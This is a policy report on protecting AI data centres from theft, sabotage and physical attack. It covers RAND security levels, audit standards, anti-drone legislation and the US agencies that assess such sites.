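Lawful opposition is far more common than violence. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local disputes, counted 142 activist groups in 24 US states in early 2025. It estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in about ten months. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 US adults found that only 33 per cent supported rapid development of AI data centres, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. Critics worry about water,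 electricity and constant low-frequency noise. Voters have removed council members who approved projects, and some communities have banned data centres.

A broken fence is a security matter and a planning refusal is not, though the refusal may cost a developer more money. Treating opponents as suspects would also make real threats harder to find, because two-thirds of the public is too large a group to monitor usefully. Security staff can instead look for behaviour such as attempts to buy explosives, repeated tests of a fence or unexplained drone flights over a substation.

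### Gladstone AI's claim about a $20,000 attack

Gladstone AI claimed in a 2025 report that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The redacted version that Perrigo read left out the method.

Gladstone's researchers spent a year on the study, interviewing national security officials and data centre operators and visiting one site with former members of US special forces. These people were well placed to notice weaknesses, but outsiders can't check the $20,000 estimate. The public details don't show whether it covers scouting the site and failed attempts, or only materials. Gladstone also has a commercial interest in the subject through its consulting work.

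The length of the outage is easier to believe than the price. A site that lost a large transformer and had no spare could easily be offline for six months, because replacements take so long to arrive. But some damage can be repaired without a replacement, as happened quickly at Metcalf.

The Gulf strikes support part of Gladstone's claim. Iran used Shahed 136 drones against the UAE sites, according to Just Security, and outside estimates often put their price at $20,000 to $50,000 each. Even if several drones hit each site, the weapons cost very little compared with a data centre. Customers were still waiting for full service more than six months after the strikes.

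The weapons were only part of the cost of the attack. By the UAE's count, Iran fired more than 540 drones and 165 ballistic missiles at the country in the first days of the war. At $20,000 to $50,000 each, the drones alone would have cost about $11 million to $27 million. Most were presumably aimed at other targets, so the cost of hitting the data centres is between the price of a few drones and that of the whole campaign. Iran also had factories, launch crews and years of practice. The fighting probably slowed the repairs too. The strikes show that a state at war can disable an expensive site for months with cheap weapons, but not that an individual with $20,000 could do the same to a guarded campus in the United States.

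### What each defence stops and costs

Chan notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are meant to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. Other measures protect against different weapons or limit the damage after an attack.

| Defence | Helps against | Does little against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between fence and buildings | Vehicle bombs | Drones and missiles | Extra land, cheap if bought before construction |
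| Walls and barriers | Vehicles and rifle fire | Missiles, and drones that come from above | Low for walls, much higher for reinforced roofs |
| Spare transformers | Long waits for replacements | Damage to the computer halls | Millions of dollars each |
| Duplicate sites | Loss of a whole site | Faults that affect every site | Up to double the cost of one site |
| Anti-drone equipment | Small drones in small numbers | Missiles and mass attacks | Equipment and trained staff at all hours |

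Distance protects against bombs because the pressure of a blast falls quickly as it spreads. At twice the distance, a bomb has to be about eight times as large to produce the same peak pressure. If the buildings occupy a square 300 metres across, a strip 100 metres wide on every side adds 16 hectares. At $1 million a hectare, that would be $16 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200 MW campus. An existing site with neighbours on every side may be unable to add any distance. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told Perrigo that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the security they need.

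A solid wall around a transformer stops bullets and hides the target from a gunman. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around important transformers to protect them from drones, though a heavy missile can still get through. Chillers need a constant flow of air, so operators can't enclose them in the same way. After the Gulf strikes, the UAE began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect the servers better, but they would still need a way to release heat.

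Spare transformers look like good value. A $5 million spare that would prevent a 90-day outage like the $648 million one in the earlier example pays for itself if the chance of needing it over its lifetime is more than about 0.8 per cent. The operator should store it well away from the transformer it would replace. A spare also helps after an ordinary breakdown, which is probably the more likely reason to need it.

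Duplicate sites protect against the widest range of attacks. Their cost depends on how many sites share the work. With *n* equal sites, surviving the loss of any one requires spare capacity equal to 1/(*n* − 1) of normal demand, and surviving the loss of any two requires 2/(*n* − 2).

| Number of equal sites | Extra capacity to survive one loss | Extra capacity to survive two losses |
|---|---|---|
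| 2 | 100% | Impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

A company that runs inference at ten distant sites can lose two of them and keep operating. Redundancy is much more expensive for a developer with one giant training campus, since a duplicate would cost billions of dollars and might sit idle. Copying the data is far cheaper. At ordinary cloud prices, storing a 20-terabyte checkpoint in another region costs roughly $500 a month. The developer should encrypt the copy and keep the key elsewhere.

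### Anti-drone powers for private companies

In May 2026, Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, asked how owners could protect one-gigawatt data centres worth $50 billion to $75 billion, and mentioned the danger of a domestic terrorist with a $3,000 drone. Fink had a financial interest in data centre security because a BlackRock-backed consortium had agreed to buy the operator Aligned Data Centers.

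US law makes it hard for a private company to stop a drone in flight. Drones count as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and radio law forbids private jamming. Some federal agencies are allowed to disable drones, and Congress extended similar powers to trained state and local police in December 2025.

The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act would extend such powers to private owners of critical infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security approves. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Matt Van Epps, both Republicans, introduced the Senate and House versions. Either version will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

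Depending on what DHS allows, the owners could use jammers, false navigation signals, nets, guns or directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The bill has no fixed list of sectors. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that large AI data centres could qualify if DHS, after consulting the Department of Energy, designated them as high-risk sites. They would not need a critical infrastructure sector of their own.

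Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would give a state power to companies that answer to their owners and have little public accountability. Randolph also worries about systems that detect and attack drones without a person's approval, and about companies using the bill as a precedent for wider powers. Cotton replies that the bill has several layers of safeguards and allows action only against a "credible threat" to the facility. That phrase could be hard to apply, because a guard may have only seconds to tell an attacker from a journalist or a protester filming the site.

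The equipment has practical limits too. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that follows a stored route doesn't need that link. False navigation signals can mislead other aircraft, a serious drawback in northern Virginia, where many data centres are close to Dulles airport. A drone that guards shoot down may fall with its explosives intact. None of these tools would have stopped an attack on the scale of Iran's.

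The best argument for the bill is that police who have to drive to the site will arrive too late, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers two kilometres in 100 seconds. This supports having trained people on the site, but they don't have to work for its owner. Companies could pay for police officers to be stationed at the few most important campuses, while their own staff watched for drones and maintained the walls and nets.

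## How the security of a site is measured

To find out which attackers a site could withstand, assessors compare its defences with a particular kind of attacker and then try some of the attacks themselves. An inventory of walls, guards and firewalls doesn't show this. The result depends on which assets and attackers the assessors include, and the most common certificates leave out much of what is special about an AI data centre.

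### The steps of an assessment

Assessors in most industries follow roughly the same steps. They list what needs protecting, choose the attacker to plan for, map the routes that attacker could take, check the controls on each route and simulate attacks. Then they report the weaknesses, and test again once the operator has fixed them.

The list of assets should include weights, checkpoints, encryption keys and research code, as well as equipment the site can't run without, such as transformers. The main danger at this stage is forgetting something. Officials at Daejeon first counted 647 systems and later found 62 more. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, use by its own staff, public service, and installations that another organisation runs. An assessor who looks only at training and public service could miss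 a copy of the model that researchers use for experiments, and a thief could steal the model from that copy alone.

An assessor chooses the attacker from RAND's tiers, and can easily pick too low a tier by judging from the price of an attack. A flaw that gives control of a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it can use it repeatedly at little extra cost. RAND also mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. A company is harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it, which matters for sites that developers build abroad.

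Next, the assessors trace how the attacker could reach each asset. Strong protection on one route doesn't make up for weakness on another. Suppose a site has ten independent routes to the model weights and a 95 per cent chance of blocking an attacker on each. An attacker who tries all ten has a 40 per cent chance of getting through. The assessors' list of routes is never complete. RAND assumes that states have methods unknown to security experts, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. On a shared campus, an assessor working for the AI developer may also have no right to inspect the landlord's cooling controls.

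Assessors check the controls by reading policies, interviewing staff and inspecting machines. Staff may not follow a written policy on a busy night shift, and samples can miss rare faults. If ten servers in 10,000 have outdated firmware, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Software can query all 10,000, but an intruder who has taken over a management controller may be able to make it report a false version.

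A *red team* is a group of specialists who test a site's security by simulating an attack. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and tests that also cover insiders. A successful attack proves that a route exists, but the operator learns much less from a failed one. After five independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. AI models can attack a network repeatedly and cheaply, as the UK institute's tests showed, but no team can imitate an OC5 operation, which would have 1,000 specialists and several years. Tests of power and cooling are also limited, because operators don't want a red team to stop the pumps while a cluster is running.

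After the report, the assessors repeat the attacks that worked. A repair may block the exact method they used but still allow a close variant. Guo and Tomlinson also point out that traditional audits cover a single moment, while the models, data and storage at an AI data centre keep changing. They want automatic logs that record in real time who has accessed the data. They add that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, so a site that passes its annual audit may be vulnerable again within days.

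### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels has a goal of stopping the matching attacker tier and a benchmark, RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed. RAND based these largely on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and staff of AI developers. It does not regard the benchmarks as a complete standard, and accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal in a slightly different way.

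| Level | Attacker tier | Examples of what the level adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | OC3 | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider threat programme, continual penetration testing | 2 |
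| SL4 | OC4 | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, trial attempts to steal the weights | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

If each layer of security independently stopped 90 per cent of attempts, two layers would let through one attempt in 100, four would let through one in 10,000, and eight one in 100 million. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off several of them, so far more attempts would get through.

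At an SL3 site, the developer keeps the weights on dedicated machines under central control. Staff use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and the most sensitive actions need approval from several people. Guards or locks protect the building at all hours, and staff regularly search it for intruders and hidden devices. RAND expects the developer to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, so on a leased campus the developer would need the landlord's cooperation. An SL2 site could keep out a professional hacker but still lose its model to a disgruntled employee, because SL2 does not cover insiders.

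At SL5, a model's weights would stay on a network with no outside connection unless the model was serving users, and even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room. Software and hardware would have to come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Engineers could not connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault, because RAND puts security well ahead of availability at this level. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies. It defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely" stop the attackers at its level, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so.

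The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. It is therefore much harder to substantiate a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 than one to have reached SL2.

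### Where developers and sites stand

Experts interviewed by RAND said that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in 2024. Since then, developers' public statements have mostly described goals. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in February 2025, recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do.

Anthropic activated a stricter security standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. It is meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. Shortly before activating it, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope, which includes employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 has a similar name, but reducing the danger from insiders is one of its central aims, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect.

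Outsiders have been pessimistic about the industry's security. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, put its fictional leading American developer at SL2 in early 2026, still working on defences against insiders and criminal gangs. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, concluded that the data centres companies are now building are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It expects companies to underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm from a breach. Individual sites could be better or worse than these industry-wide judgements suggest, and a developer that rents several campuses may protect its weights well at one and badly at another.

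### Work towards SL5

In May 2025 Thiergart described the SL5 Task Force as a group of about 40 people who wanted US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the task force had written a preliminary standard, and its technical group alone had 100 members. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim for 2028 or 2029 and want a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

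The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Machines that use the model weights would go into *weight enclaves*, which are isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Hardware would cap the data leaving an enclave, and only tested, signed code could run inside. The rooms would follow US rules for handling highly secret intelligence. They would have radio shielding and pairs of interlocking doors, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

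Some of the draft's requirements may prove unachievable. Current accelerators lack several of the required protections, and chipmakers need years to add them. No existing method reliably detects data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The enclave rules could prevent developers from training one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day.

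RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and describes SL5 sites that operators could build now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction. This is consistent with RAND's earlier pessimism because these sites would only run finished models, with limited connections and fixed software. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but they would not suit a training campus or a popular chatbot. The sites still need detailed design and prototypes.

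Others are working on less ambitious standards. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists Thiergart's talk on SL5, but also talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework for an AI data centre security standard. An SL3 standard would probably help more sites in the next few years than an SL5 one, since it relies much less on technology that nobody has built yet.

### What existing certificates cover

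Operators already show customers certificates and audit reports as evidence of good security. The best-known schemes differ in what the assessor examines.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls, against criteria from the US accountants' institute | An auditor's report, for a single date (Type 1) or a period of months (Type 2) |
| ISO 27001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing information security risks | A certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks |
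| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets federal requirements based on SP 800-53 | An authorisation that US agencies can rely on |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Whichever controls an organisation has selected from a catalogue of more than 1,000 | No certificate of its own |

A company largely decides what its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits cover. It could obtain an ISO 27001 certificate for its customer service and leave out the cluster where it trains models. A SOC 2 report always covers security, but the company chooses whether it also covers availability. FedRAMP is more prescriptive, but it covers only services that the government uses.

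Many other schemes derive from SP 800-53. NIST groups the controls in SP 800-53 into low, moderate and high baselines, and specialists write *overlays* that adapt a baseline to a particular kind of system. The SL5 draft is a partial overlay.

RAND's levels include some of these schemes. Its SL3 benchmark includes SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP's High requirements. A site could meet FedRAMP High and still lack other parts of SL4, such as the four independent layers.

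Standards bodies have begun to write rules for AI computing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has published version 1.1 of a framework with 247 control objectives and audit materials, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The European standards body ETSI has set requirements, including access control and data protection, for platforms that host AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

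### What the standards omit

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, with the needs of a site that trains leading models. The think tank found that the standards work well in the environments they were written for, which did not include AI training.

The standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, so an auditor could confirm that a company encrypts its customer records without asking how many copies of the weights exist. There is also no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or the sabotage of a training run, which makes them harder to plan for or compare.

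Monitoring inside accelerator networks is harder, because conventional security equipment inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a site, but in training most of the traffic flows between accelerators. If 100,000 accelerators each had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, they would exchange 40 million gigabits a second at full speed. Inspecting all of it would take 40,000 firewalls that could each handle a terabit a second. Much of this traffic also goes directly from one machine's memory to another's, bypassing the operating systems where monitoring software usually runs.

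The Foundation for American Innovation adds that an intruder in the management network can affect a whole cluster, and that buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make the hardware. Pausing the training run in the earlier example for a day to investigate a suspected attack would cost $7.2 million in computing time, so managers may be tempted to let the run continue.

Until a dedicated standard exists, the think tank recommends an overlay on SP 800-53's high baseline, with the strictest protection for checkpoint storage and the management network. An overlay seems sensible because auditors already know SP 800-53. But the study assumes one owner and one user, while at Abilene the landlord, the cloud operator and the AI developer are different companies. A standard for such a campus would also have to state which company is responsible for each control.

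### From supercomputers to SP 800-239

NIST has approached AI data centres through its work on scientific supercomputers. SP 800-223, from 2024, divided a supercomputer into the four zones and described the threats to it. SP 800-234, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), is an overlay that adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53 to these machines without slowing them unduly. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* dates the overlay's draft to 1 May 2025 and its final version to 4 May 2026. SP 800-239, which Guo and Tomlinson released as a draft in July 2026, examines how AI data centres differ from supercomputers and what new threats follow.

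The supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the high baseline. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information. Guo and Tomlinson intend to use the supercomputer overlay when NIST writes guidelines for AI data centres. If NIST kept the moderate baseline, the guidelines would suit a university cluster better than a data centre that a foreign intelligence agency wants to steal from.

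In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson describe threats and possible solutions as groundwork for later guidelines, so an auditor could not yet certify a site against it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, overstates the document's role by presenting it as implementing the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Companies may use SP 800-239 voluntarily, and it does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. It covers only the computing environment, not the building or its power supply.

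The draft also does not fill the main gaps in existing standards. Guo and Tomlinson say that categorising the security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and model weights is important, but they don't propose categories. They recommend monitoring communication between processes without explaining how to do it at the speed of a training cluster. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and does not appear to have published a response or a revised version by early December.

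### One grade for a whole site

Suppose a site has all the SL4 measures, and a foreign intelligence agency with $10 million can't copy its weights remotely. But its transformers stand outdoors, with no spares and no protection from drones. One person on an OC2 budget could try to disable the site with the $3,000 drone that Larry Fink mentioned. The drone might miss or do little damage, but a customer couldn't judge that risk from the SL4 grade.

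Separate ratings are more informative than an average, which would describe neither risk, or the lower of the two results, which would hide how well the site protects its weights. US federal agencies already rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. For most systems they then apply the highest of the three ratings to all three, but for national security systems they keep the ratings separate. RAND has also developed a separate five-level scale for research methods, which are much harder to contain than weights.

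RAND's levels are for weight theft and can't be used unchanged to measure availability. Some of the protections, such as guards and supply chain checks, would help with availability, but others could make an outage worse. SL5 forbids any system for recovering lost encryption keys, so an accident that destroyed the keys would make the encrypted weights useless. Under the SL5 draft, a backup too large for the enclave's outgoing limit would have to leave on an encrypted disk. If a courier collected one disk a day, an attack could destroy up to a day of training.

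Thiergart and colleagues include availability among their goals, but they mean the availability of models and research, which a copy in another building can preserve. Their physical controls are designed to keep people out and stop signals from escaping, and don't cover explosions or drones. A developer whose weights survive an attack can look for other machines to rent, but a hospital that relies on the service needs it to keep running.

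The data centre industry rates availability on its own scale, the Uptime Institute's Tiers I to IV. A Tier IV site should keep running after any single equipment failure. The scale is a good test of resistance to breakdowns, but an attacker can damage the main and backup equipment together, much as Iran disabled two of Amazon's zones at once.

To measure availability under attack, an assessor would need to specify the attacker, how much of the service survives and how long full recovery takes. For the hypothetical site, the results might look like this:

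| Attacker's aim | Result | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights remotely | Resists an OC4 operation | A red team tries to move a dummy file of the same size off the site |
| Alter a checkpoint | Resists a single insider | Staff plant a harmless change and see whether the signature check detects it |
| Interrupt power for an hour | Resists the loss of one grid connection | The operator disconnects it in a planned drill |
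| Stop the site for 90 days | Fails against one person with an armed drone | Engineers check for spare transformers and time the transfer of work to another site |

The last result also depends on what the operator has elsewhere, so two buildings with identical defences could deserve different ratings.

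## Which bodies assess AI data centres now

No US agency is responsible for assessing how well a whole AI data centre is protected against theft, tampering and interruption, though several cover parts of one. Most publish voluntary advice or set conditions for government contracts, while the energy regulators can fine companies that break their rules. A site that trains models for a private developer and does no government work may never have a federal security inspection.

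### The NSA and section 6601

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. It can order federal agencies to fix weaknesses in systems that hold classified information, including any that an agency runs in a commercial data centre. It can't inspect a company's other systems unless the company agrees. Its AI Security Center works with companies on that basis. Congress wrote the centre into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, as Lawfare notes.

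In June 2025 two Republican and two Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919. The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on vulnerabilities in "advanced AI data centers" and at the companies able to develop the most dangerous models. The NSA would also have had to identify any security levels that required substantial government involvement. For those levels, it would have had to describe a hypothetical government project to build advanced AI in a highly secure setting, with security clearances, access controls and emergency plans.

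Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, S. 3202, in November. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) dropped the hypothetical project, replaced "data centers" with "associated computing environments", and added sabotage, which the House bill did not cover.

Congress enacted a shorter text instead of passing either bill on its own. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) is in the intelligence division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. The section's wording is closer to the Senate bill's, but its duties are lighter than those in either bill.

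| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the NSA must look for vulnerabilities | "Advanced AI data centers" and leading developers | AI systems, their computing environments and the supply chain | "Advanced artificial intelligence technologies" and their supply chain |
| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States and other well-resourced groups | States |
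| Visits to AI facilities | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Optional |

The NSA can study data centres under Section 6601, which covers the parts of the supply chain that would let a state compromise the availability of AI systems. A cooling controller could be one of them. But the NSA could also satisfy the section with a document about software and model weights that barely mentions buildings, electrical transformers or pumps. The visits that Congress dropped would have helped the NSA study those buildings and equipment, although neither bill gave it a right to enter a site without the owner's consent.

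Congress also gave up its means of checking progress. Section 6601 requires the NSA to publish guidance but sets no date. The House timetable would have required a final report by 14 September 2026, and the Senate timetable by 18 December, counting from the day section 6601 became law.

The NSA does not appear to have publicly released anything labelled as the section 6601 guidance by early December 2026, but it has published related material. In September it joined the FBI and CISA in warning about Chinese companies' distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In October the NSA (2026) announced joint advice with CISA and NIST on preparing for AI-related incidents. On 8 December it said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with those companies, according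 to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*.

None of this shows whether the guidance exists. The law lets the NSA share it in classified form with companies it chooses, so some developers may already have a copy. That would help them, but a landlord or cooling contractor whose staff lack security clearances could not read it, and Congress and the public could not easily judge whether it covered data centres.

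### CISA's reduced capacity

CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, and it can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device. It has no general power to inspect a private data centre. It has mainly helped private operators by assessing their security free of charge when they ask. It also publishes warnings, such as those about Volt Typhoon, and a catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

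CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since President Trump returned to office, as McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress cut about $300 million. For 2027 the administration has proposed a budget of roughly $2.49 billion, $386 million (13 per cent) below the 2025 level.

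The losses affect assessments directly. In late August 2026 CISA dropped six types of cybersecurity assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. They may be redundant for a large cloud company that can hire its own testers, but small water utilities often can't. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told McKay about utilities with a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in their spare time. An AI data centre that relies on such a utility for cooling water may therefore lose more from the cuts than its own security budget would suggest.

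CISA is trying to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has promised "hundreds" of new staff, and the President has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, as permanent director. A strategic plan from October 2026 sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's services and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council doubts the recovery will last. He told McKay that the 2027 budget proposal would cut most or all of the remaining field operations that help infrastructure operators.

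Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, directed CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain AI-based defences. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, in which companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches matter most. This could shorten delays like the one in patching the MegaRAC flaw in management controllers. However, participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse can't make an operator install a patch.

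### NIST, CAISI and the Defense Department

NIST writes standards but has no power to inspect or fine anyone. Its draft on AI data centres is not binding. NIST standards become binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires them, as Pentagon contracts do with SP 800-171.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. By October the NSA was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's current term for AI in general. CAISI mostly examines what a model can do, such as how well it can hack, while a data centre assessor examines how well the site protects the model.

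Executive Order 14409 has the same emphasis. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order requires the government to protect the copy it receives, but doesn't require an assessment of how well the developer protects its own. The government could therefore conclude that a model is highly capable of hacking without examining the data centre that holds its weights. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

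The Defense Department has more leverage because it is a customer. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information must report cyber incidents to it within 72 hours, and its counterintelligence and security agency reviews private sites cleared for classified work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the main provisions of the 2026 defence act, which extends these powers to AI. Section 1512 requires a security policy for every AI system the department uses, covering risks such as counterfeit parts, poisoned data and unauthorised access. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the models the department buys or develops.

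Section 1513 matters most for data centres because it covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) instructs the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to weigh the costs of each requirement against the benefits. Lawfare points out that the resulting standards will go into all relevant procurement contracts, so they will bind suppliers, unlike NIST's publications. But they will apply only to work for the department, so a developer that runs military AI in one building and trains its next model in another could meet every requirement without changing the second building.

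The defence act for 2027 may add a little to these arrangements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, which is only one chamber's proposal, includes a strategy for building private data centres on military bases and security standards for AI agents across the defence department, according to the committee's summary. A data centre on a base would have military guards and a controlled perimeter, which few commercial campuses can match. The committee's list of cybersecurity and AI provisions does not include a duty to assess private data centres elsewhere.

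### The energy regulators

FERC and NERC have the strongest powers of the bodies considered here, but they cover the narrowest subject. NERC and its regional partners audit the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. If FERC approves the standards that NERC submitted in November 2026, operators of computing sites of 50 MW or more will also come under this system.

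The auditors will check compliance with those standards, which don't cover whether an intruder could reach the chillers. The Department of Energy assesses risks to the energy sector, but a campus's transformers and backup generators belong to one of the sector's customers, and the department's responsibility for them is unclear.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The task force reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

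The President did not specify the Super Intelligence Force's powers at its launch (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so it may cover data centres. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

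CISA has no seat on the task force, although the President said the group would coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure companies. Geller (2026) pointed out the omission the day after the announcement, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Clayton has the intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign threats, and Michael has the Pentagon's contracts. CISA is the agency with regular contacts at water utilities and power companies, and the task force would need those contacts to assess anything outside a data centre's fence.

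### Reporting incidents and sharing information

Assessors who don't know which attacks have succeeded have to guess which ones to test. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would help. It requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA has a final rule in force. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. In June 2026 the American Security Project still described the lack of mandatory reporting as a problem for data centres.

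The 2024 proposal would cover most large companies in the 16 existing sectors. A big data centre operator would probably qualify through the IT sector, without any new designation. Theft of model weights would probably be a reportable incident, because the proposal includes a substantial loss of confidentiality. If a company failed to report, CISA could ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Justice Department. A drone attack or an accidental battery fire would fall outside the law because neither is a cyber incident.

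Other reporting rules cover only some companies or some kinds of harm. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report the theft of model weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence agency could therefore steal an unlisted developer's weights without either rule requiring the developer to tell anyone.

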